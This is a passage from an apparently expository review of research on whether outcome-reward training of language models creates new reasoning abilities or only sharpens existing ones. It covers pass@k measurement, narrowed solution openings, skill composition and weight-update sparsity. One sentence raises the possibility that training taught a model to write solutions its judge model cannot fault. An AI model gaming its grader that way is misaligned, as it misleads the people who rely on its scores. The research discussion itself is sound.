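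They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems using DAPO, the GRPO variant. On ordinary pass@K, the base model caught up, as it had in Yue and colleagues' experiments. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every K up to 1,024. The gap was widest on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data was collected, so the base model couldn't have memorized their solutions. In one lucky success, the base model assumed that a rhombus centered on the origin was a square, put its center somewhere else, and still got the right answer, 480.

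The advantage didn't extend to every test. On MATH500 and AMC23, a smaller competition set, the base model could produce sound solutions given enough attempts, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement. When Wen and colleagues started from a distilled 7-billion-weight model, reward training left no clear gap in mathematics at large K, even on the stricter measure. In programming, two reward-trained models that started from the same distilled model kept a lead up to 1,024 attempts, one on most versions of LiveCodeBench and the other on its latest version. Guessing can't explain that lead, and it contradicts the programming result of Yue and colleagues, who used other models and training recipes.

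All the CoT-Pass@K results depend on how accurately a model checks the solutions. There were too many to check by hand, so Wen and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, check each one three times. They report results for solutions that passed at least one check, most checks or all three, and they inspected difficult cases themselves. Repeating the check helps with random errors but not systematic ones, because a model that tends to miss a certain kind of mistake will probably miss it all three times.

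A large K also magnifies the effect of the judge's mistakes. Suppose a model reaches the right answer through bad reasoning in 2% of its attempts, and the judge wrongly accepts one in twenty of these. The chance of at least one false success in 1,024 attempts is then about 64%. Such errors would help the base model, so they can't explain why it lost. The opposite error could explain it, because a judge that rejects sloppy but basically sound solutions, such as the one about the town's residents, would penalize the base model's looser style. Wen and colleagues acknowledge a related possibility, that training taught the model to write solutions in which this particular judge can't find a fault.

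They ran one test that relies less on the judge. They fine-tuned fresh copies of the base model on solutions written at different stages of the reward training, then tested each copy on AIME. Copies trained on later solutions scored higher, even among solutions the judge had marked as flawed. So the reasoning improved in some way that helps solve new problems, but the judge's verdicts capture only part of that improvement.

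Wen and colleagues explain this improvement in reasoning as a form of selection, so it need not mean that the model learned new reasoning. They assume that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Suppose 10% of attempts are sound, and that sound attempts succeed 90% of the time and the others 5%. Under GRPO, the average advantage is then about +2.2 for a sound attempt and −0.2 for an unsound one, so training favors sound reasoning even though the program checks only the answer. This works only if the base model already produces some sound attempts. Selection is also imperfect, because an unsound attempt that reaches the right answer gets the same credit as a sound one. After 400 steps, the model answered most of its training questions correctly nearly every time, yet on these questions the judge typically accepted the reasoning behind only about 70%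 of the correct answers. Once every answer to a question was correct, the advantages were zero and the rewards could no longer improve the reasoning.

### Losing the opening move

Pass@k can overstate the base model's ability, because the model may reach some answers by luck, and it can understate the trained model's ability if training has narrowed the range of approaches the model tries. *LUMOS* (2026) notes that pass@k does not measure how many different correct solutions a model finds. If a problem has five solutions and training eliminates four, pass@k may not change. But a model that learns to start every problem the same way will fail whenever that start leads nowhere, even if it could have carried out another approach successfully.

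*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) separated the two abilities with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 with 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 or 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. A program can list every valid solution and group them by their first number and operation, which Zhou and Li call the entrance. Both solutions here share the entrance "4 ×".

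In one experiment, Qwen2.5-3B was trained with rewards and sampled 320 times on each of 150 new puzzles. Between steps 50 and 275, pass@1 rose from 0.051 to 0.285, while pass@256 fell from 0.596 to 0.385. The share of all valid solutions that the model found fell from 0.337 to 0.111. At step 275, the model solved no puzzle that it had missed at step 50, and it failed to solve 33 that it had solved then, even with 2,048 attempts at each.

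Failing those 33 puzzles 2,048 times in a row did not mean that the model couldn't do the arithmetic, although pass@k is usually read as showing that it had lost the ability to solve them. Zhou and Li tested this by writing a workable first number and operation into the model's own failed attempts, which they could do for 32 of the puzzles. The model then completed a valid solution from that start 17.6% of the time. Reopening a failed attempt without supplying an operation also led to some valid solution in 11.7% of cases, so part of the recovery came from making the model try again.

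The probabilities also changed mostly at the start. Zhou and Li measured the probabilities that the model gave, at steps 25 and 275, to valid solutions written by their program. The probability of each token fell by an average factor of about 90 up to the first operation and about 1.3 after it. The model could still finish solutions from 28 entrances that it had used at step 50 but never chose in 320 attempts at step 275. Its success rate when given these entrances was 0.475 before and 0.529 after, a difference well within the margin of error.

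This also explains why more randomness doesn't restore the lost range. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which flattens its probabilities, until its output was as varied as the base model's, but it still did worse than the base model at large k. A higher temperature adds variety everywhere, including in the arithmetic, where it mostly causes mistakes. Zhou and Li had more success mixing some of the weights from step 50 back into the later layers of the final model, which raised the share of valid solutions found from 0.111 to 0.152 with no loss of accuracy.

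Zhou and Li measure the narrowing from step 50 because fewer than 3% of the base model's outputs had a valid format. The base model's pass@256 was 0.228, lower than the final model's. Some of that gain probably comes only from learning to format answers. Comparing pass@k before and after training can therefore combine a gain in formatting with a loss in variety and show only the net change.

Countdown is a small task, and longer problems leave more room for mistakes after the opening, but Zhou and Li found a similar pattern in models with 7 and 14 billion weights on six sets of mathematics problems. In the 7-billion-weight pair, reward training raised average pass@1 from 0.379 to 0.510 and left pass@64 almost unchanged, while the first calculation became much less varied. On one word problem about cookies, the base model worked backward from the final count in 10 of 64 attempts and the trained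 model in none, although both could solve the problem. Reward training doesn't always narrow the openings. In OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-weight model that had already gone through two other training stages, it raised pass@64 from 0.784 to 0.828 and left the openings nearly as varied as before.

### What pass@k leaves open about the inside

Pass@k depends only on how often a model's attempts succeed, and very different internal processes can produce the same rate. For example, a problem might have six steps, each with two legitimate moves, only one of which leads to the solution. A model that can carry out every move but chooses blindly succeeds on average once in 64 attempts, which gives it a pass@256 of 98%. Its CoT-Pass@K would be just as high, because every step of a successful attempt is sound. No judge could tell from a single solution that the model chose its moves blindly.

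A trained model that picks the right move every time scores about the same as the base model at k = 256, so comparing them at large k would show almost no change even if training had to create the signal behind those choices.

We can infer more about a model's internals from its success rate when we know the rate for blind search. If the base model solved the six-step problem in 10% of its attempts rather than 1.6%, something in the network would already be favoring the good moves. Countdown allows this comparison because a program can enumerate the moves, whereas nobody knows the blind rate for ordinary mathematics problems. Given an entrance, the model at step 275 finished a valid solution 21.2% of the time, against a reference rate of 7.0% calculated from the possible continuations, so some information was guiding its choices. At step 50, it finished 11.3% of the time. The model had become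 better at completing solutions, but success rates can't show whether it was using an old signal more or had formed a new one.

Rare successes show that the base model can carry out the individual steps, at least when the reasoning is sound and has not been found in the training data. Outcome-reward training then only has to teach the model to choose among those steps. The trained model's reliable success on a problem would be harder to explain as selection if the base model had failed on it thousands of times, even when given the start of a solution.

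## Has outcome training taught models to solve what their base models could not?

Several research groups have trained models that solve problems on which the base model failed in every attempt. These are the strongest cases against the sharpening account, but each could have a more ordinary explanation. The base model might have succeeded with more attempts, or a teacher's hints might have supplied what was missing. A base model can also fail because of errors that have little to do with reasoning, such as putting its answer in the wrong place.

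### Longer training

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that reward training extends what a model can solve if it runs long enough. The most striking gains came in graph-coloring puzzles. Wu and colleagues studied the same long training run and found that the model lost more solvable questions than it gained.

On most versions of the puzzle, the starting model can match the trained model if given enough attempts. On graphs with 15 vertices, the trained model always succeeded on its first attempt, while the starting model did so 10% of the time. With 16 attempts per graph, the starting model solved 60% of the graphs, and with 512 it solved all of them. It needed 64 attempts to solve all of the standard version and 2,048 to solve all of a harder one.

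On graphs with 20 vertices, the trained model solved 88% on the first attempt, while the starting model solved none in its first two attempts at each. The scores are all close to multiples of 0.02, which suggests about 50 graphs per version, and so about 100 attempts by the starting model. If each vertex adds the same chance of error, a success rate of 10% at 15 vertices should fall to 0.1^(20/15), or about 5%, at 20, which would mean about five successes. But if errors depend on the number of pairs of vertices that could clash, which rises from 105 to 190, the expected number of successes drops to one or two, and a score of zero is not very surprising. So the best case from *ProRL* may be a larger version of a puzzle that the starting model could already solve occasionally.

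### Following 265 unsolved problems

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked a model's success on individual problems through an ordinary training run. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, for 20 passes over about 7,500 competition problems, with eight rollouts per problem. They tested it on 976 other problems from AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench, with 256 attempts at each. Before the reward training, the model solved 711 problems at least once and never solved the other 265.

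After two passes, it solved 70 of the 265. After 20 passes, it solved only 38 of them and failed 152 of the 711 it could solve at the start.

Chen and colleagues argue that the overall fall in pass@256 therefore hides real gains. They start from the slope of pass@256 with respect to a problem's success rate p. The slope is 256(1 − p)²⁵⁵, which falls from 256 when p is zero to about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when p is one in eight. Once one rollout in eight succeeds, further training on that problem can make the model more reliable but can hardly raise pass@256. It can still narrow the model's range of approaches, which lowers pass@256 on other problems. They are right that a falling total is compatible with new abilities, but how much this matters depends on how solid the 70 new solutions are.

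The 265 must include some problems that the model could already sometimes solve before training, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail 256 times in a row in about 8% of cases. Chen and colleagues calculate how likely each new solution is to arise by chance. Suppose a problem has c correct attempts after training and none before. If the model's success rate on it never changed, each correct attempt was equally likely to fall in either batch of 256, and the probability that all c fell in the later batch is C(256, c) / C(512, c).

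| Correct attempts out of 256 | Problems after 2 passes | Problems after 20 passes | Probability by chance, for the smallest number in the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 70 | 38 | 50% |
| 2 or more | 27 | 17 | 25% |
| 5 or more | 3 | 3 | 3% |

By this test, only three new solutions at either point are hard to attribute to chance. The other checkpoints add a little evidence. Across all six, the model had five or more correct attempts on 11 problems at one or more checkpoints, and it solved 68 problems at two or more checkpoints in a row. But testing at six checkpoints also gives the model more opportunities to solve a problem by luck.

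One control would be to sample the untrained model another 256 times and count how many of the 265 problems it solves. The base model's pass@k scores allow a rough guess. Going from 128 to 256 attempts added between 3 and 10 percentage points on the three test sets, or about 38 problems. If another 256 attempts added nearly as many, the untrained model would solve about as many new problems as the fully trained model did, and half as many as the model did after two passes. On that estimate, early training did help, mostly by slightly raising very low success rates, which the sharpening account also predicts.

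Formatting may explain some of the rest. The base model's score on OlympiadBench is 71% when calculated from the tracking counts, but 78.5% in the main results. The most likely reason is that scoring was stricter in the tracking experiment than in the main evaluation, where a correct answer in any box in the response counted. The difference is about 48 problems, so some of the "unsolved" problems may have had correct answers that the scoring missed. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the gain from short training to better instruction following and more visible answers.

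Chen and colleagues also trained the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder test sets. The model would have learned nothing from these failed groups under GRPO, but they used a rule that makes every failed attempt less probable.

A model could improve without receiving credit for a single correct solution because eight failed attempts are weak evidence that a problem is out of its reach. A problem that the model would solve within 256 attempts 99% of the time still produces eight failures in a row 87% of the time. Suppressing the most common wrong answers to such a problem leaves more probability for the correct ones that the model already writes occasionally. That would let the model solve more problems in practice without teaching it a solution it had never produced. Chen and colleagues then built a method that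 gives most of its weight to groups of attempts that all failed. At 256 attempts, it roughly matched the base model on Minerva and OlympiadBench and raised AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30 in a single training run.

### A curriculum with a teacher

Cai and colleagues report much larger gains from their moving curriculum. They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion weights on MATH500 and two years of AIME. Across the five models, there were 538 cases in which a model failed a problem in all 256 attempts. After three rounds of the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that they had solved before. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reward training on the same models lowered it by 0.5.

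The teacher's 20 to 43 worked solutions per round may explain part of the gain, and Cai and colleagues report no run with the teacher alone or the curriculum alone. A few dozen solutions can't contain the answers to hundreds of other problems, but they can teach general problem-solving habits. Cai and colleagues prompted the teacher to check its reasoning halfway through and to try an alternative approach, and both habits are useful on almost any problem.

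The starting scores are also suspiciously low. At least three of the five "base" models had already gone through instruction tuning or distillation. One of them, the distilled 8-billion-weight model that Wen and colleagues trusted to judge mathematical reasoning, solved only 15.2% of MATH500 on the first try, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model, solved 49.8%. Models that reason at length do badly if they run out of tokens before they reach an answer, and Cai and colleagues state no token limit for their tests. If truncation caused the low scores, training could have made problems "solvable" just by shortening the reasoning. Ordinary reward training, with no teacher, took Qwen3-8B from 12.2% to 36.7% on AIME 2025 at 256 attempts, slightly more than the curriculum did.

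Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. The pass@256 scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the reported count is 86. The trained Qwen2.5-7B's first-try accuracy on MATH500 is 63.9% in one table and 46.1% in another. Qwen2.5-7B, the closest of the five models to a purely pretrained one, learned to solve 15 of its 50 unsolved problems (30%), compared with 42% overall. These results suggest that a staged curriculum with a little teaching can help a model solve problems it previously could not, but they are weak evidence that outcome rewards caused the improvement.

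### When better steps add up to a new ability

As in the earlier example of ten corrections, gains on single steps can make a model much more likely to solve a long problem. If a solution has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it solves the problem about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 8% of the time.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* tests this idea with problems in four artificial algebraic systems. In one, each element is a string of three letters, and combining two elements means adding the alphabet positions of their corresponding letters, counting A as 0 and starting again at A after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The training problems had one operation, and the 800 test problems had two to five. The experiment trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 12 billion weights for 100 steps of GRPO.

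Before training, the models failed some of the test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of those problems at least one time in eight, and their success rate on that 22.6% averaged about 60%. The models had never received a reward for a problem with more than one operation.

The paper concludes that training created a new capability because it defines a model that fails despite exhaustive sampling as lacking the capability. But 128 attempts are far from exhaustive. In the paper's own example, a problem with five steps at 30% each is solved 0.24% of the time. A model with that success rate has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 91% chance in 1,000. The same problem would therefore count as beyond the model in most tests of 128 attempts and within its ability in most tests of 1,000, and no particular number of attempts separates an old skill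 from a new one. For the 50-step problem at 80% per step, a 95% chance of seeing one success takes about 210,000 attempts.

So whether the gain is a new skill again depends on whether one counts steps or whole solutions. The gain on whole problems appears to have come from better steps. After training, the success rate on whole problems closely followed the product of the success rates on their steps, with correlations of up to 0.96.

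The multiplication explains how gains on short problems lead to a large gain on long ones, but it can't explain the gains on short ones. Average reward on the single-operation problems started near zero and rose sharply, so the models were not just improving at operations they had already mastered. They may have learned to format their answers or apply the rules more carefully, or they may have formed a new procedure for each system. However, the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some of the single operations they had been good at.

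The calculation assumes that steps fail independently, but in real reasoning they often don't. A model that misreads a problem will get many steps wrong together, and one that notices its mistakes can recover from a bad step. *DeepSeek-R1* reported that this kind of checking increased during training, so a model can get better at long problems without becoming more accurate at any single step on the first try.

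### Do rewards teach a model to combine skills?

Making each step reliable helps only if the model can also combine the steps. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, asked whether rewards can teach a model to do this. They used invented functions that transform strings of letters, so the model can't have memorized their combinations from the web. For example, if f reverses a string and g doubles every letter, then g(f(ab)) is "bbaa".

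The model first learned the individual functions through next-token prediction. Reward training on combinations then let it solve combinations it had not seen, including longer chains than any in the reward training. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these effects, and neither did reward training on single functions. Yuan and colleagues explain in a blog post about the work that the model trained on single functions became very good at them but still failed to combine them.

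This is probably the best evidence that outcome rewards can teach something general. But composition isn't new just because the functions are, since pretraining text is full of nested formulas and code that people evaluate from the inside out. Rewards may have led the model to apply that familiar procedure to unfamiliar functions. The comparison with next-token training also changes two things at once, because a reward-trained model learns from its own attempts as well as from scores. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that reward training only makes a model more likely to give answers it already gives. In the same post, Yuan and colleagues argue that this view holds only for tasks on which the base model already has a decent pass@k.

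Their failure with single functions seems to contradict the algebra experiment, where training on single operations was enough. The results may differ because the algebra problems need only a familiar kind of chaining, in which the model combines two elements, writes down the result and combines it with the next. If the models could already do this, they only needed to become more accurate on each operation.

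Other experiments suggest that reward training can extend a model's existing habit of combining skills but has difficulty creating one. The problems in *Select and Improve* (2026) are chains of smaller problems in a finite number system, where each result feeds into the next. The reward training used chains of three to five parts. When the model had already seen worked examples with two parts, this training greatly improved its performance on the longer chains. Without those examples, it didn't improve at all, even though it could solve every part separately. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' work.

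*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports the same pattern for chains of four string functions. A model trained with rewards from the start stayed below 3% accuracy, even with twice as many training tokens. Another copy reached about 40% after a warm-up on worked combinations, and rewards then raised it to about 50%. With functions that keep the string's length unchanged, which are easier, accuracy was 48% after the warm-up and 61% after rewards. In both cases, most of the ability to handle these chains came from imitating the worked combinations.

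Groups of rollouts that all fail could explain why these experiments disagree. A model that can't yet combine two functions will almost never get a chain of four right, so nearly every group fails. Yuan and colleagues found that even simple combinations in the reward training were enough, and some of a model's attempts at those will succeed. Cai and colleagues cite a controlled study, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025), for the similar condition that training problems should be at the edge of what the model can do.

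### Where the gains stop

Combining skills is easier in some fields than in others. *OMEGA* (2025) tests whether models can combine mathematical skills in one solution. After reward training on two skills separately, models often solved more than 69% of the problems that needed just one of them, but in almost all cases they failed when a problem needed both. The exceptions involved closely related skills.

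Models seem to combine programming skills more readily than mathematical ones. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tests Qwen3-4B-Instruct on writing programs that simulate objects moving inside boxes. After training on features such as a rotating box, a moving box and gravity, the model was tested on new pairings, such as a box that both rotates and moves. Its share of fully correct programs on these pairings rose from almost zero before training to between 60% and 70%. The paper attributes the difference from *OMEGA* to the kind of combination involved. A programmer can often join two pieces of simulation code with few changes, but a mathematical problem that needs two skills may also need an idea about how they fit together.

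Both papers also tested problems that required an approach absent from the training set, and found accuracy near zero after reward training. In the simulations, for example, the model failed on objects whose paths repeat perfectly, where a good solution depends on discovering a new regularity. With reward training, these models learned to combine their existing methods in new ways, sometimes impressively, but did not learn new methods.

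The order in which abilities appear is another clue to what the models learn. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown, the number puzzle that Zhou and Li used, and drew each solution as a tree. The expression (a + b) × (c − d) is balanced because its two halves have the same number of operations, while a − (b × (c + d)) leans to the right. Reward training taught the models to solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, and puzzles whose solutions had new tree shapes. The models mastered shallow, balanced trees first and stayed weak on right-leaning trees, even compared with other trees of the same depth.

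An expression's shape evidently affects how hard it is to solve, even when the operations are the same. Success must therefore depend on more than the number of steps and the reliability of each, so the model must also be learning something about how to organize a solution. Right-leaning trees may be harder because the model writes from left to right, so it has to commit to the first number and operation before it has worked out what the rest of the expression will produce.

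### Who gets the credit at the frontier?

All these models are small by commercial standards. The most advanced systems can attempt open problems in mathematics, such as those left by Paul Erdős. A correct solution would be new in a stronger sense than anything above, because the grader would not already know it and the training text would not contain it, unless it was in a forgotten paper. It would show that the whole system can find solutions no one had found, but not which part of its training made that possible.

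A frontier system differs from its base model in more than outcome-reward training. Its developers may also have trained it on worked solutions from other models, and they may let it run programs, search the literature, or make many attempts and keep the best. To attribute a new ability to outcome rewards, researchers would need to compare the system with the model from just before that training, given the same tools, the same checks on its answers and at least as many attempts. Outside researchers rarely have access to that earlier model.

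Even with access, the test could be very expensive. Suppose the trained system solves an open problem once in 100 attempts and its base model solves it once in a million. Researchers would need to run the base model about three million times for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

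## What do the changes in the weights show?

Anyone with a model's weights from before and after reward training can subtract one set from the other, whereas testing the base model for rare successes can take millions of attempts. Researchers who compared the weights found that reward training changes them surprisingly little. These measurements alone don't support the conclusion that training only sharpened what the base model could already do, even though such a small change seems unlikely to have built anything new.

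### Few weights change, but in nearly every matrix

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of ten published models before and after reinforcement learning. They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001, and found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same, including 86.0% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Ordinary imitation training left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The models cover seven algorithms, but several of these, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers rather than from a check on the result.

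A similar proportion of the weights changed in nearly every weight matrix. Two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training with every weight frozen except those that had changed the first time. They did this for DPO and for PRIME, a method that also scores individual steps. With PRIME, the restricted run scored 72.2% on MATH500 and the ordinary run 69.8%. At least 90% of the weights ended within 0.00001 of their values in the ordinary run, and all of them within 0.0001. However, the weights might all have been within 0.0001 of those values before training too. For one of the published models, loosening the tolerance from 0.000001 to 0.00001 raised the share of weights counted as unchanged from 73% to 96%. The researchers also had to use the first run to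 identify which weights to train, so the experiment shows that training could work without changing the other weights, but doesn't show that the selected weights were necessary.

Training without rewards can also produce sparse weight changes. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate its own correct solutions, about 91% of the weights stayed the same. When they used DPO on text unlike the model's own, only about 7% stayed the same. Sparsity seems to depend mostly on whether the training text is already probable under the model.

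### Sparse and low-rank changes

A sparse update changes few entries of a matrix, while a low-rank update may change every entry but can change the output in only a few independent directions. Here are two possible updates to a 3 × 3 matrix, row by row.

| Update A | Update B |
|---|---|
| 0.01, 0, 0 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 |
| 0, 0.01, 0 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 |
| 0, 0, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 |

Update A changes three of the nine entries and has rank 3. Given inputs (a, b, c), it adds 0.01 × (a, b, c) to the output, and this addition can point in any direction. Update B changes all nine entries but has rank 1. It adds 0.01 × (a + b + c) to each component of the output, so the addition always lies along the line (1, 1, 1).

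Reward training produces updates more like A. In four models, Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates had an average rank above 99% of the maximum, and they infer that the few changed weights span almost everything the matrices can represent. But even tiny random errors can produce high rank. They would raise update B to rank 3, although its effect would still lie almost entirely along one line.

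*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) shows how much the measured rank of an update depends on the cutoff for counting a direction. In SmolLM2-360M, a small model, an update from imitation training had 95% of the maximum rank when the count included every direction at least 1% as strong as the strongest, but 46% when the cutoff was 10%. Pure noise scored over 96% at both cutoffs. These updates didn't come from reward training, but a rank of 99% means little there too without a comparison to noise.

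### What rounding hides

Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with two or three significant digits. Neighboring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight has to move by about 0.00006 to round to the next value. At a typical learning rate for reward training, one step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so it takes about 20 steps in the same direction to change the stored value.

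Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured this effect in five models over 400 steps of GRPO. At each step, training pushed on about 99% of the weights, yet about 99% of the stored values stayed the same. The training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where small changes add up and some eventually become large enough to change the stored value. So a weight whose stored value never changed may still have been pushed at every step. This could include some of the roughly 70% of weights that Mukherjee and colleagues had described as untouched in their PRIME run.

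Their fixed tolerance also misses some changes. Stored values near 0.001 are less than 0.00001 apart, so a weight can change and still count as unchanged. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the count with a tolerance that scales with the size of the weight. They found that between 36% and 92% of the weights stayed the same under reward training. The lowest figures came from the long *ProRL* runs, which changed more than 60% of the stored weights. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which storing the weights in 32 bits removed most of the sparsity but did not improve performance.

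Much of the sparsity therefore comes from small steps and coarse rounding. Imitation training usually takes larger steps, which probably explains part of why it changes more weights than reward training does. The low count of changed weights is still accurate for the model people run, because a change that rounding removes can't affect its output. But it is a poor measure of how much of the network the training was acting on.

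Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because small updates in a consistent direction would add up in the precise copy until they changed the rounded weights too. They compared five runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-weight model but used different data and algorithms. The sets of weights that changed overlapped more than chance predicts, and the weights that contribute most to each matrix's strongest directions were less likely to change. Small weights are also the easiest to change in bfloat16, so rounding could produce some of this pattern. A further experiment is harder to explain by rounding. When they froze the large weights that contribute to the strongest directions and trained the other 70% or so, the run closely followed ordinary training. Training only the half of the weights that contributes most to those directions worked worst.

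Reward training therefore leaves the main structure of each weight matrix nearly intact, while imitation training distorts it more. A new feature could still form in the weaker directions.

### Training thirteen numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, asked how small the change could be if they restricted it on purpose. They froze the whole network and replaced each weight matrix W with

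W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V hold the two strongest directions of W and their strengths, the P matrices are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the numbers v. All the layers can share the same few numbers.

GRPO with 13 of these numbers (26 bytes) brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Imitation with the same 13 numbers reached 83%. The size of the gain is unclear because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in the text and 88.2% in a table.

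The instruction-tuned model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3 to 50.1 when training could change only 13 numbers, to 53.2 with 196, and to 55.2 when training could change all 7.6 billion weights. Thirteen numbers thus gave about two thirds of the full gain. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which hadn't gone through instruction tuning, 196 numbers gave only 29% of the full gain, compared with 87% for the instruction-tuned model. The large gains from changing so few numbers may therefore depend partly on earlier instruction tuning.

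The updates also act through the strongest directions of each matrix. Ordinary reward training tends to avoid these directions, but reward training can evidently succeed without avoiding them.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and only has to change its style, for instance by giving longer answers. That is plausible for word problems, since a method for solving them wouldn't fit in the 26 bytes that the 13 numbers take up. But a small adjustment can make a large network compute something it never computed before without containing the method itself, because its effect depends on the billions of frozen weights it acts on.

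### One bit per rollout

Morris and colleagues explain the efficiency of reward training by how little information a reward contains. If a model passes with probability p, a pass/fail result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when p is one half, 0.08 when p is 0.01, and zero when the model always fails. A group of k rollouts can therefore supply at most k bits. Morris and colleagues argue that a model learning by imitation gets far more information but can't tell which parts of it matter, so it has to store irrelevant details as well.

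DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts each, or about 5.3 million rollouts. Leaving aside the format reward, the checks on its answers supplied at most one bit per rollout, or about two thirds of a megabyte in total. That is very little compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining.

Pass/fail rewards carry little information, which limits how many different models training can produce. If the starting weights, the questions and the random numbers used for sampling are fixed, the final weights depend only on the rewards, so n pass/fail rewards can lead to at most 2ⁿ different final models. This doesn't limit how much any of those models differs from the base model, so it doesn't rule out that training builds a new representation.

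The rest of the information comes from the model's own computation. If a model finds a 5,000-token solution, a one-bit reward is enough to reinforce all of it without containing the solution. The result of a chess game carries at most about 1.6 bits, since it can only be a win, a draw or a loss, yet AlphaZero, with the help of its search, learned its chess features from such results. So the one-bit argument shows that rewards can't specify a long solution, but it doesn't settle what a network can work out for itself when rewards determine which attempts are kept.

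### An exact meaning for reweighting

So far, reweighting has meant changing the probabilities of texts. It can also have an exact meaning inside the network. If the weights move only a little, then usually

f(x; θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · Δθ

Here x is the text so far, f is the score that the network gives to a possible next token before the softmax, θ₀ is the base model's weights and Δθ is the change in those weights. The gradient ∇f gives the score's sensitivity to a tiny change in each weight. These sensitivities vary with the text, but the base model determines them all, and training only sets how much of each to add to the score.

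Theorists say a network that follows this formula throughout training is in the lazy or linearized regime. They call the sensitivities "features", although these are not directions in the activations. The alternative is feature learning, in which the weights move far enough to change the sensitivities.

A single invented unit shows the difference. It receives two signals from earlier in the network. One, x₁, is 1 if the result written on a line is even and 0 if it is odd. The other, x₂, is 1 if the correct result is even and 0 if it is odd. If the two differ, the line contains a mistake. The unit computes

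h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − b)

with b at 2.05. The sum of the signals never exceeds 2, so h is always zero, and it stays zero if b changes very slightly. The linear formula therefore predicts that changing b will do nothing.

If training lowers b to 1.95, h becomes 0.05 when both signals are 1. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 40h is then 1 when the signals differ and 0 when they agree, so a simple probe can detect the mistake. No weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ alone could do that. The 5% change in one weight has created a feature for errors that the linear formula doesn't capture.

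### How close is real training to this regime?

In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested the linear formula on published models. They used the actual change in weights to build a linear approximation of each trained model, then measured the KL divergence between the approximation's predictions and the trained model's. The divergence was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four reward-trained models, compared with 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained by imitation. The strongest directions in the activations also moved much less under reward training than under imitation.

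This is good evidence that rewards keep a model closer to the linear regime than large-scale distillation does, but it is weaker evidence that nothing new formed. A model that had hardly changed would also get a low divergence, and the results table doesn't give the distance between each trained model and its base. The divergences are also per token, and a gap of 0.05 per token adds up to 50 over a 1,000-token solution, so the approximation might fail on problems the trained model solves. A stronger test would generate whole solutions with the approximation and check the answers.

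Nguyen and colleagues attribute the lazy regime to primacy bias, in which early learning interferes with later learning. They first trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others, and then trained it with GRPO, rewarding correct answers. The more uneven the digit frequencies were in the first stage, the fewer weights changed in the second and the longer the network took to learn the rare digits. When the network started from random weights instead, reward training didn't narrow the range of digits it could recognize.

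Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct only on hard mathematics problems. As they extended the run from 512 to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 fell because the model forgot easier problems. But its success on problems that the base model had never solved rose steadily, and the linear approximation began to lose accuracy. Luck in sampling might explain some of these new solutions, but it wouldn't easily explain a steady rise. The timing suggests that solving new problems is associated with leaving the linear regime, but it doesn't show that one causes the other, since the forgetting happened over the same steps.

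### Good models are common near the pretrained weights

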